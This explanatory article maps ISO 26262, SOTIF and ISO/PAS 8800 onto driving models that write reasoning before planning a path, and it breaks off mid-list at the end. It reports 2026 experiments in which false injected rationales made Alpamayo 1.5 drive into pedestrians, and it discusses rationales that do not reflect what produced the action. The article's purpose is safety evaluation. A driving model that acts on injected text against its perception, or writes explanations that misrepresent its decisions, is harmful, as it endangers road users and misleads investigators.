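# Language reasoning in vehicle control systems under SOTIF and ISO 26262

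## What is language reasoning in a control system, and which standards apply?

Some automated-driving models write a short explanation in ordinary language before they output a path for the vehicle. For example, if a person steps onto a crossing ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h along a city street, the model might write "Pedestrian on the crossing, so I will slow down and stop before the line." It then outputs a trajectory, a list of positions and headings for about the next six seconds. That is long enough to include the whole stop, because a car braking gently from 50 km/h, at 2.5 metres per second squared, comes to rest after about 5.6 seconds and 39 metres. Without braking, it would travel 83 metres in six seconds.

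The text is the model's *rationale*, which researchers also call its chain of thought. The steering and brakes follow the trajectory. The text may be read by an engineer, a passenger, other software or no one. Engineers who have to show that such a car is safe work mainly with two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): ISO 26262, on functional safety, and ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO finished both before models of this kind were common, and neither has a term for a rationale. An engineer deciding whether a wrong sentence is a fault, a weakness or outside the standards therefore has to apply more general definitions, and their exact wording matters.

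### Models that write and drive

A model of this kind is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images and text, such as the navigation instruction "turn right at the next junction", and outputs both language and a driving action. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on very large collections of images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it further on driving videos, each paired with the path the vehicle took. To get written reasoning, they add short texts, written by human annotators or another model, that state what mattered in the scene and how the driver responded. The trained model generates its rationale one word or word fragment at a time. It generates the path either in the same way or through a separate module at the end of the network.

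Developers add written reasoning partly to make a driving system easier to inspect. Older automated-driving software consists of separate modules, one of which lists the objects around the car, so an engineer can check whether a pedestrian is on the list. A single network that goes from camera image to path doesn't allow this check, and written reasoning may restore part of it. Developers also hope for better driving in rare situations. Driving recordings contain few police officers waving traffic through a red light, but the text and pictures used to train the original model contain plenty about police officers. A model that first describes the scene in words may be able to use that training. Language models also do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, which might help with driving decisions too.

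All of this could come true even if the model doesn't base its path on the words. A model can write "stop" but output a trajectory that continues through the crossing, or write "stop for the pedestrian" but stop because the car ahead stopped.

### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. An *item* is the system, or combination of systems, that provides a vehicle-level function. An *element* is any part of an item, whether a system, a component, a piece of hardware or a unit of software. ISO has no example with a VLA, but the mapping seems straightforward. The automated driving system is the item, the VLA is one of its elements, and the rationale and the trajectory are two outputs of that element.

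ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) describes a progression from fault to error to failure in Part 10, its guidelines, and defines each term in Part 1, its vocabulary. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make an element or item fail. An *error* is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. A *failure* is the temporary or permanent end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. Faults come from random hardware breakdown or from systematic causes, meaning mistakes in design or specification. ISO counts every software fault as systematic because software does not wear out. The progression repeats from layer to layer, since a component's failure is a fault at the level of the item. Some failures of the item become hazards if the surroundings allow them to contribute to an accident. ISO's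 example is a car that bucks, or jerks suddenly, as it starts to cross an intersection.

ISO 21448 instead addresses hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. According to ISO (2022), typical causes are a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly, a function that handles variations in sensor input poorly, and unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm. These factors matter particularly for machine learning. The underlying cause of such a hazard is a *functional insufficiency*, which can be of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in a requirement, such as an incomplete specification of the following distance for a cruise control. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the technology, such as the range of a sensor.

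An insufficiency can cause harm only when a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of a driving scenario, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the mistake. When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element, ISO calls the result an *output insufficiency*. It may lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour by itself, or only in combination with output insufficiencies of other elements.

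The two chains look like this next to each other. The last row applies them to the pedestrian and is not ISO's.

| | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Fault: an abnormal condition in hardware or software | Functional insufficiency: a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology |
| What brings it out | The fault shows itself; no particular road scene is necessary | A triggering condition in the driving scenario |
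| In the element | Error, then failure | Output insufficiency |
| In the vehicle | Malfunctioning behaviour | Hazardous behaviour |
| Pedestrian example | A corrupted memory cell moves the end of the trajectory past the crossing | Low sun washes out the image, the model misses the person and plans no stop |

Both chains end in a hazard. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour of the item. ISO 21448 adapts that definition, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". Under either definition, a hazard leads to injury only if the pedestrian is there and everyone involved fails to avert the collision.

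People also enter the SOTIF chain through *indirect misuse*, which is conduct that does not cause the vehicle's error but makes it harder to control. An example is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free motorway assistant. If a camera meant to detect inattentive drivers misses this one, the system has a second functional insufficiency with its own triggering condition. ISO 21448 therefore covers how the system deals with its users as well as the path the vehicle takes. ISO's overview of causes also lists under this standard poor interface design that confuses or overloads the user, and the "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms".

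The border between the standards is less clear than the table suggests. ISO concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. It distinguishes them partly because they need different remedies. The other reason is that ISO 26262 covers faults that make the system deviate from its intended functionality, which is assumed to be safe, whereas ISO 21448 covers whether that functionality and the technology that implements it are good enough.

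ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 overlap most on bad specifications. Part 10 of ISO 26262 traces systematic faults to "design or specification issues", and an insufficiency of specification is one half of ISO 21448's central concept. In the withdrawn first edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), a note under "failure" stated that incorrect specification is a source of failure. ISO removed the note in 2018 and defined failure in terms of the manifestation of a fault.

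The test of deviation from the intended functionality is hard to apply to a trained network, because nobody wrote down how the network should recognise a pedestrian. Some cases are still easy. A programming mistake that loads the wrong version of the trained model is a fault. If the right version has never learned to recognise a person half hidden by a van, that looks like a performance insufficiency. Other cases fall between these, such as errors caused by careless labels in the training data. These errors have a definite cause in development, like a systematic fault, but appear only in particular scenes, like an insufficiency.

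Under ISO 21448, engineers can also call a limitation a *potential* functional insufficiency if they have not yet shown that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The standard includes potential triggering conditions too. The "potential" category is likely to be useful for rationales, because finding a wrong sentence is much easier than showing that it changed what the car did.

### From a hazard to an ASIL

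Both standards demand more effort for some defects than for others. Under ISO 26262, engineers make this distinction in the concept phase, which Part 3 covers. They define the item and carry out a *hazard analysis and risk assessment*, which identifies the hazardous events they need to prevent, mitigate or control. For events above a threshold of risk, they write at least one *safety goal*, a top-level requirement for the vehicle, and give it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or *ASIL*, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply and how rigorously. The only rating below A is QM, for ordinary quality management, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) notes that QM is not an ASIL.

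ISO uses an airbag to illustrate how hardware requirements are derived from a hazard. One hazard is that the bag deploys when it should not, so the safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it. The functional safety concept might call for a redundant function that detects collisions, and the technical safety concept might call for two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits. Both circuits have to close before the bag inflates.

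Three factors determine the ASIL. Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. In the highest exposure class, E4, such situations make up more than a tenth of operating time. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including the driver, passengers and people outside the vehicle, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. At C3, fewer than nine in ten could do so.

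An example hazard for a driverless taxi in a city centre is "the vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian in its path". The rating here is an illustration, and a real team would have to justify each step of it.

- **Severity:** a car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h can easily kill, so S3.
- **Exposure:** a city-centre taxi spends a large part of its time near people who are crossing, so E4.
- **Controllability:** there is no driver to brake, and the pedestrian may have a second or less to jump clear, so C3.

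Only the combination of S3, E4 and C3 gives ASIL D. Engineers often reproduce the standard's table by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. If any of the three classes is 0, no ASIL is assigned. If the car has an attentive driver who would normally brake in time, controllability improves to C2 and the rating drops to C. If the same supervised car works mostly on country roads, where pedestrians are in its way only a few per cent of the time, exposure falls to E3 and the rating to B.

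The ASIL expresses how bad it would be if the behaviour occurred, without considering how likely the fault is. The development effort that follows is supposed to make the behaviour unlikely. The rating attaches to a safety goal for the vehicle and passes down to the elements on which the goal depends. An ASIL D rating applies to the sentence "I will slow down and stop" only if the developers place a safety requirement on the text.

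ISO 21448 has no such ladder, and developers instead set an *acceptance criterion*, which represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a *validation target*, a value that helps them argue that they have met the criterion. The standard suggests that the criterion could be one accident per some number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, and the target could be an endurance run of some number of hours without hazardous behaviour, but it leaves the numbers open. If hazardous events occur at a constant rate and the test driving is representative, a run with no events supports, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than about three divided by the length of the run. To argue for less than one event per million hours, a developer therefore needs roughly three million hours without a hazardous event.

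### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

Hours matter so much in ISO 21448 because of how the standard classifies scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over a period of time, and any driving function will meet an enormous number of them. SOTIF sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. The pedestrian example can illustrate these areas.

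A person crosses in daylight in full view, and the car stops. The developers have tested this many times, so the scenario is known and not hazardous. They also know that the model tends to miss people against a low sun. That scenario is known and hazardous, so they have to address it, perhaps by improving the model, adding a radar or keeping the car off the road at certain hours. There are also unknown and hazardous scenarios, which nobody has thought of and in which the car would not stop, perhaps when a person in a mascot costume is on the crossing. This area causes most of the difficulty because nobody can write a test for it directly. The last area, unknown and not hazardous, holds the scenarios that nobody has considered but that the car would handle correctly.

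SOTIF work aims to shrink the two hazardous areas. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing and simulation, describes the goal as proving that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and that further unknown, unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely. ISO 21448 covers known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses. Tests against known scenarios check sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. To find unknown scenarios, developers drive long distances or vary simulations at random, and they estimate how much risk remains. Once a test fleet has met the mascot, that scenario is known and hazardous, and after a fix that works it is known and harmless.

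Neither dividing question is about what the model wrote. Suppose the car stops for the pedestrian, but its rationale refers to a traffic light that does not exist. The scenario is not hazardous by the standard's test, because hazardous behaviour is something the vehicle does. A safety engineer might still regard the invented traffic light as a warning about nearby scenarios where the same confusion would affect the path. Under ISO 21448, the engineer can treat that concern as a potential insufficiency, which somebody must investigate.

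### What ISO added for AI

In 2024, two years after ISO 21448, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full International Standard. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems, and extends ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. Both older standards still apply, and hazard analysis remains part of the vehicle-level work under them.

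The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as sources of undesired behaviour in AI elements. The term "output insufficiency" already appeared in ISO 21448, in a note to the definition of functional insufficiency, but ISO/PAS 8800 treats the concept much more extensively. It provides a causal model of how these insufficiencies arise in AI systems, uses the model to derive safety requirements, and gives guidance on limiting how often they occur. It also sets out a reference life cycle for AI safety, with guidance on training data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring after release.

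The guidance applies wherever developers can foreseeably place safety requirements on an AI component. The component may perform the function itself, as a VLA that outputs the trajectory would, or serve as a safety mechanism, as would a second model that reads the rationale and can veto the path. ISO says the document gives no detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology moves so fast. It concentrates on principles from which each project can build its own assurance argument. According to the ISO catalogue, it covers mainly machine learning in general and does not go into the details of specific methods, including deep neural networks. Here too, developers will have to work from general principles when they assess chains of thought.

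ISO/TS 5083:2025 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry. It classifies systems by how a safety function uses the AI and by how well existing safety standards apply to the technology.

### Where the documents stand

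Most of these texts are under revision. The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, from 2018. ISO marked the standard's vocabulary for revision on 8 July 2024, and a third edition is at the working-draft stage, before the committee draft and public enquiry. The comment period on the working draft of the new vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026. The draft of Part 7, on production and operation, is at the same stage, and its scope still excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems. If the final version keeps that exclusion, the division of labour between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 will remain.

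ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality*, is still in its first edition, from June 2022, and the British Standards Institution lists it as current but under review. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. Its catalogue also lists two abandoned preliminary projects for a successor, ISO/PWI PAS 8800-1 and 8800-2. The revision may still be under way, since a committee can drop a preliminary project and register the work in another form, but it is unclear what form the next version will take. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) and ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) are also in their first editions.

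Omnex, a consultancy that trains car suppliers in these standards, expects a second draft of the revised ISO 26262 in the last quarter of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, according to its *Automotive Standards Update*. It expects the SOTIF revision to reach the draft International Standard stage only at the end of 2028. The gaps it lists for the ISO 26262 committees to close include the validation of machine learning, the handover between car and driver, and assurance while the system is running, but not written reasoning. Developers who put a VLA on the road before 2028 will have to base their safety arguments on the 2018 and 2022 definitions.

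## Does the vehicle's path depend on what the model writes?

An engineer who applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a driving model needs to know early on whether changing the model's text would change how the car drives. If it wouldn't, a wrong sentence can cause harm only through a person or program that relies on it. If it would, a false "the road is clear" can contribute to a collision, just as failing to detect a pedestrian can.

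To test whether the path depends on the text, researchers change the text, hold everything else constant and check whether the path changes. Watching the model drive is not enough, because the text and the path may both be responses to the same pedestrian. Two groups published such experiments on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 model in 2026. One describes the text's influence as strong and the other as weak, although their measurements differ less than their conclusions.

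### Three routes from text to path

In the Alpamayo models, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short rationale. As it processes each piece of an image and each word, it stores intermediate results in a *KV cache* so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache is in effect an internal record of everything the model has seen and written. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a second, smaller network called the action expert uses this record to generate a path. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five or ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion then converts these pairs into positions and headings for the next 6.4 seconds.

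In symbols, each step of the refinement is

a(t + δ) = a(t) + δ · v(a(t), o, Reason)

where a(t) is the current draft of the accelerations and curvatures, o stands for the images and past motion, Reason is the text, and v is the correction that the action expert computes. The text enters every step, but so do the images, and nothing in the formula fixes how much each of them counts. If the images alone were enough to predict the path during training, the action expert could have learned to ignore the text. That would be a waste, since writing a rationale of 40 word fragments takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each plan.

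AutoVLA, a research model, writes its reasoning and then its *action tokens* in a single stream, without a separate path decoder. Each action token stands for a small movement from a fixed list. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that any edit to the reasoning directly changes the context from which the model predicts these tokens.

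ORION, another research model, answers questions about what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do, in that order. It then processes the images and its answers again and compresses the result into a single *planning token*, a list of numbers that a separate planner uses to generate the path. The planner doesn't receive the text, so the text can affect the path only through this token.

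All three designs allow the text to influence the path, and none of them guarantees it.

### Training the path and the text to agree

NVIDIA's developers knew that a model trained only to imitate examples could plan a motion that didn't match its written reasoning. In one of their examples, the rationale correctly called for the car to stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the planned motion stopped halfway and never resumed. They therefore added a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same scene and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

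One part of the score is a reward for reasoning-action consistency, meaning that the planned path carries out the manoeuvre stated in the rationale. A program translates the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and compares the two by fixed rules. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't extract a recognised driving decision from the text. Two other rewards cover the quality of the reasoning, which another AI model grades from 0 to 5 against a reference text, and the quality of the path, including whether it leads to a collision.

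| Training | Consistency (0–1) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only good reasoning produced much better text, but the text matched the driving less often than before. Judging a driving model by how sensible its explanations sound can therefore be misleading.

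The jump to 0.85 is impressive, but NVIDIA measured it on a research model with 0.5 billion parameters, a twentieth the size of the Alpamayo models that outside researchers have tested. The more basic limitation is that the reward measures whether the rationale and the path agree, not whether the rationale caused the path. A model could earn the full reward by choosing its path from the images alone and then describing that path accurately. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for *faithfulness*, the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the action.

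### Replacing the text in a simulator

In June 2026, a team at Uber's AV Labs directly tested whether a model's text affects its driving. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator. The team first measured agreement by sorting both the text and the commanded speed into "accelerate", "maintain" and "decelerate", allowing for ambiguous cases. ORION's text and driving agreed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. Agreement was often much lower for Alpamayo 1.5, with 47% within ten metres of a crossing pedestrian and 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car that blocked the lane. The team attributes much of this mismatch to timing, because Alpamayo slows down early and its text still calls for deceleration when the car is already creeping along.

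Judged by agreement, then, ORION's text is the better guide to its driving. The team checked this by replacing the text, in four steps:

1. The model receives the camera images as usual and writes its rationale.
2. The researchers replace the rationale with a prepared text in the same style.
3. The model processes the replacement as if it had written those words itself. For Alpamayo this rebuilds the KV cache, and for ORION it replaces the answers in all three rounds of questions.
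4. The model generates a path from the same images and the same random numbers, and the researchers compare it with the original path.

To check whether the replacement procedure itself disturbs the model, the team also ran a null control called *selfsplice*, which removes the model's own text and puts it back by the same procedure. Alpamayo's planned paths were identical, and ORION's differed by less than two millimetres three seconds ahead. Any larger change in a planned path must therefore come from the words.

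ORION's path depended on the text but not on what the text meant. On an empty city street with a green light, the team injected texts about a pedestrian in the lane, an animal in the lane and a red light. Each should have shortened the path but instead lengthened it by about 20 centimetres at three seconds. When the car drove with these texts in place, its average speed rose from 6.45 metres per second to more than 8.

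The team then took a rationale that ORION had written while braking and injected it at every step of another run. The rationale describes a clear road and recommends keeping speed, yet it shortened the path in 81.9% of steps, by 44 centimetres on average. Shuffling its words barely changed the effect, with the path shortened in 81.4% of steps, by 43 centimetres. The researchers had noticed that the word "depicts" appeared in all of ORION's rationales on this route, so they also injected a text consisting only of that word. This shortened the path in 90.4% of steps, by 85 centimetres. With 150 repetitions in each answer, the path was 3.7 metres shorter. ORION seems to have learned associations between its driving and superficial features of the text, such as length and certain words. Its good agreement score probably arises because the text and the path both depend on the same images.

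Alpamayo 1.5 behaved very differently. On the same street, a sentence that began "Stop for the stationary car in the lane" shortened the planned path by 39 centimetres at two seconds. A similar sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 35 centimetres, and a sentence that called for acceleration lengthened it by 8 centimetres. All three effects were in the direction a human reader would expect from the words.

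Differences of a few decimetres add up because a driving model makes a new plan many times per second, and each plan starts from the slower car that the previous one produced. When the team let the car drive with the sentence about the stationary car injected at every step, it was 2.1 metres behind its normal run after two seconds, 10.2 metres behind after four and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 (95% confidence interval for the last figure: 17.1 to 23.0 metres). These are differences in distance driven; no single planned path shrank by 20 metres. A steady deceleration of slightly over 1 metre per second squared, less than half that of the gentle braking in the crossing example, would have about the same effect.

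On an empty suburban road, with no falsehood planted, Alpamayo 1.5's own rationales mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car got stuck in all four runs. When the researchers replaced these rationales with the acceleration sentence, the car finished the route every time.

In the reverse test, the team put a real obstacle on the road and, at every step, injected an instruction to accelerate because the road ahead was clear. Without the injection, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three out of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it dominates the view.

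That explanation is plausible, but four runs per condition are very few. Four crashes in four runs are compatible with a true crash rate of 40%, and no crashes with a rate of 60%, so the difference between the two pedestrian positions could easily be chance. The test also kept the false sentence in place throughout the approach, whereas a model writing its own text might soon correct itself. The experiment therefore shows that a false rationale can cause a crash, but not how often a model would write one. Alpamayo 1.5 does sometimes fail to mention a pedestrian in its lane. Its text mentioned the person in 76% of cases at 10 to 20 metres and in 86% at closer range.

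Testing in the CARLA simulator may have inflated the effects measured for Alpamayo. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on recordings of real roads, which look different from CARLA's computer graphics, and a model that has trouble interpreting the images may rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues chose CARLA because licensing restrictions ruled out a test on familiar data. They treat their effect sizes for Alpamayo as upper bounds but expect the direction of the effects to hold on real images. ORION doesn't have this problem because its training data came from CARLA.

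### Editing the text in recorded scenes

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, published the second study in October 2026. They used recordings of real traffic, including 349 events in the format that NVIDIA built Alpamayo for. In this kind of test, the model plans a path from a recorded scene without driving a vehicle, and the researchers measure how far the path moves when they edit the text.

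The researchers edited the model's rationales in five ways. Three changed the meaning: a language model rewrote the stated decision (so that "nudge left" might become "nudge right"), a template negated it, or the researchers inserted a decision from another scene. The other two removed the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with dots of the same length. As a control, the researchers reworded each rationale without changing its meaning. The reported effect is how far an edit moved the path on average, minus how far the rewording moved it.

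For comparison, Manalu and colleagues also blanked out the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of that movement, calculated from the distances they report.

| Model and recordings | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's recordings | 19% | 18% | 14% | 0% | 3% |
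| Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA's recordings | 15% | 3% | 2% | 7% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's recordings | 10% | 1% | 4% | 26% | 17% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM recordings | 8% | 1% | 1% | 19% | 17% |
| ORION, DriveLM recordings | −1% | 4% | 1% | 7% | 8% |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, this agrees with the simulator result. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three changes of meaning, and the effects were 14 to 19% as large as the effect of blanking the cameras.

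The zero in Alpamayo 1.5's row means that the model planned almost the same path with no rationale as with a harmlessly reworded one. It can apparently plan without the text, but a wrong rationale shifts its path.

Manalu and colleagues also changed the images without editing the text. They erased an object that the model had cited, such as a stopped truck, and reran the model. The new rationales never referred to the missing object as still present, so the text did respond to the scene, but the path did not always change with the text. In one case, the text switched from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for a different vehicle, while Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed roughly the same.

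### Strong or weak?

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong because they compare it with no effect. The shift from a braking sentence was about as large as the normal variation between measurements, and chance could hardly explain it. Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because they compare it with the loss of all camera images, about the most drastic thing one can do to a driving model. The two findings are compatible, since an effect can be far from zero and still be a fifth as large as the effect of losing all images.

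A rough calculation puts the simulator result on the same scale as the result from real recordings. If the simulator's shift of 39 centimetres at two seconds comes from constant extra braking, the extra deceleration is about 0.2 metres per second squared, and the gap would grow to about 4 metres by the end of a 6.4-second path. In the real recordings, edits that changed the meaning moved the end of the path by 1.6 to 2.1 metres more than rewording did. The simulator effect is roughly twice as large, as expected if unfamiliar images make the text more influential. The comparison is loose, because Manalu and colleagues measured displacement in any direction and Nguyen and colleagues only forward distance, but it suggests that the two groups found much the same thing.

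They also tested different kinds of movement. In the simulator, every injected sentence concerned speed on straight roads. In the recorded scenes, many of the edits concerned small movements to the left or right, where a successful edit might shift the car by only half a metre. The simulated car also followed its altered plans, so small shifts accumulated, whereas each recorded scene produced a single plan.

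A third experiment is harder to reconcile with the others. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 incompatible rationales, including an emergency stop, a left turn and a right turn, yet the planned paths stayed close together. The experiment used a single scene, and the researchers present it only as proof that such a case exists. They judged the result by whether the plotted paths visibly spread apart, so they might have missed a shift of a few decimetres. However, the paths also stayed close together when the researchers hid the camera images and the motion history. If weak images let the text determine the path, the text should have had the most influence then. The decoder may fall back on a default path because an empty input is so unlike anything in training, but one scene can't settle this. Chembu and colleagues also found, as the other studies did,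 that the path hardly changed when they removed the rationale and kept the images.

It is also uncertain whether NVIDIA's consistency reward produced the coupling in Alpamayo 1.5. Both groups say the R1 model they tested, unlike 1.5, had no reinforcement learning, and both found it less sensitive to the meaning of the text. In the simulator, the braking sentences shortened R1's path by only 4 to 7 centimetres. The reward is a natural explanation, since a path that follows the text is one way to earn it. But the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), shows that NVIDIA also moved to a newer version of the underlying vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2, so Manalu and colleagues are wrong that the two models differ only in their final training. Nguyen and colleagues also list additional training data as a difference. Neither group tested Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's larger, current model,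 which also had reinforcement learning.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

In a test without any edits, the KAIST study by Manalu and colleagues selected scenes in which a model's rationale committed to moving left or right, and checked on which side the planned path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes (93%). Alpamayo 1.5's matched in 71 of 155 (46%), which is no better than chance. At the median, its "left" and "right" paths ended only one centimetre apart.

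There are two reasons to doubt that Alpamayo 1.5's statements about direction are worthless, as this would imply if taken literally. The first is that whether a path ends to the left or right of the car's current heading depends on the bend of the road as well as on what the driver does within the lane. At 50 km/h, a car covers 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, staying in the lane puts the end point about 19 metres to one side. Even a radius of four kilometres, which most drivers would call straight, moves it a metre to the side. "Nudge right for the parked van" on a road that curves gently to the left would therefore count as a contradiction, however well the car carried it out.

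The second reason is that a nudge is temporary. NVIDIA's labelling rules for Alpamayo define it as a brief offset to gain clearance, so if the car has passed the van and returned to the centre of its lane after six seconds, its end point does not show that it nudged.

AutoVLA may be only weak evidence against this. Its path matched its text in 66 of 74 scenes from the same set of NVIDIA recordings, but it committed to a direction only about half as often as Alpamayo 1.5, and its "left" and "right" paths in the other set of recordings ended seven metres apart. This suggests that it was mostly describing turns, for which the end point is a good test. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn, which would explain how the path could match the text so often even if the model makes little use of the text's meaning.

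Road curvature could therefore account for much of the 46%, although nobody has shown that it does. One way to control for curvature would be to measure each path against the centre line of the lane. Another would be to use the data Manalu and colleagues already have from changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" in the same scene. The road stays the same, so any sideways difference between the two paths must come from the text. They report how far such edits moved the path, but not whether it moved to the side named in the new text. Until someone checks this, the evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's path follows the meaning of its text is much stronger for braking than for steering.

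### Faithfulness against robustness

Nguyen and colleagues describe the choice between the two kinds of model as a trade-off. The more closely the path depends on the text, the better the text explains why the car acted, but the more harm a false sentence can do, such as steering the car into a pedestrian. NVIDIA recommends using the rationales of Alpamayo 2 Super to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path generation. Investigators can use them for that only if the path depends closely on the text. With a model like ORION, they would learn very little about why the car braked from a log entry such as "pedestrian ahead, slow down".

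The measurements suggest that the trade-off is less simple than this. ORION's loose coupling protects it from false statements, but a meaningless string of repeated words still shortened its path by metres. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which ignores the meaning of its text is safe from whatever appears there. Alpamayo 1.5 carries the risk of tight coupling without an obvious benefit while driving, because deleting its text hardly changes its path.

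NVIDIA reports that in difficult scenes, a model trained with rationales predicted paths with 12% less error than one trained on paths alone. That result comes from the small research version, so it may not carry over to Alpamayo 1.5. If it does, the advantage may come mainly from learning to explain driving decisions, and much less from writing an explanation each time. A developer could then train the model with rationales and switch them off on the road. That would stop false sentences from affecting the braking, but it would also leave the investigator with no explanation.

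## When is a written rationale a safety-relevant output?

Under ISO 26262, an element is safety-related if its failure can contribute to violating a safety goal. The standard applies this test to elements and has no term "safety-relevant output", so applying it to a single output of a VLA extends the standard. This is useful because the trajectory always goes to the steering and brakes, while the text can go to several places or nowhere.

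A safety goal guards against injury to people. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that damage to property, including the car itself, doesn't count. The words "road is clear" can't injure anyone by themselves, so engineers have nothing to rate for severity, exposure or controllability, and the rationale has no ASIL of its own. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how requirements inherit their ASIL from a safety goal. Whether a rationale needs such a requirement depends on who or what uses it.

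*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, uses a narrower test and counts software as safety-related only if it contributes to implementing safety requirements. A developer could therefore keep the rationale out of scope by never assigning it a safety requirement, even if it influences the car to move towards a pedestrian. ZVEI limits this loophole by also expecting developers to show that software without safety requirements can't interfere with software that has them.

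### From a pedestrian at the kerb to a requirement

A driverless car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h. Its VLA writes "road is clear", and just afterwards a pedestrian who has been standing near the kerb steps into the lane 30 metres ahead. The steps below come from ISO 26262, but the numbers and the wording of the requirements are illustrative.

The hazard is that the car keeps its speed when a person enters its lane. The ratings used earlier for a driverless taxi (S3, E4 and C3) make this ASIL D. The safety goal might be "the car brakes in time for a person entering its lane whenever braking can still prevent a collision", which includes nothing about text.

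Engineers then refine the goal into functional safety requirements, refine those into technical ones, and allocate each to an element of the design, as *AD-EYE* (2019) describes. The functional requirement needs a time limit. The car needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h under hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared. It covers the other 18 metres in 1.3 seconds, so full braking has to begin within 1.3 seconds of the pedestrian's first step. If a false sentence delays it to 1.5 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

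The rationale enters only at the technical level, and only if something uses it. If the path decoder reads it, developers could protect the 1.3 seconds with any of these requirements:

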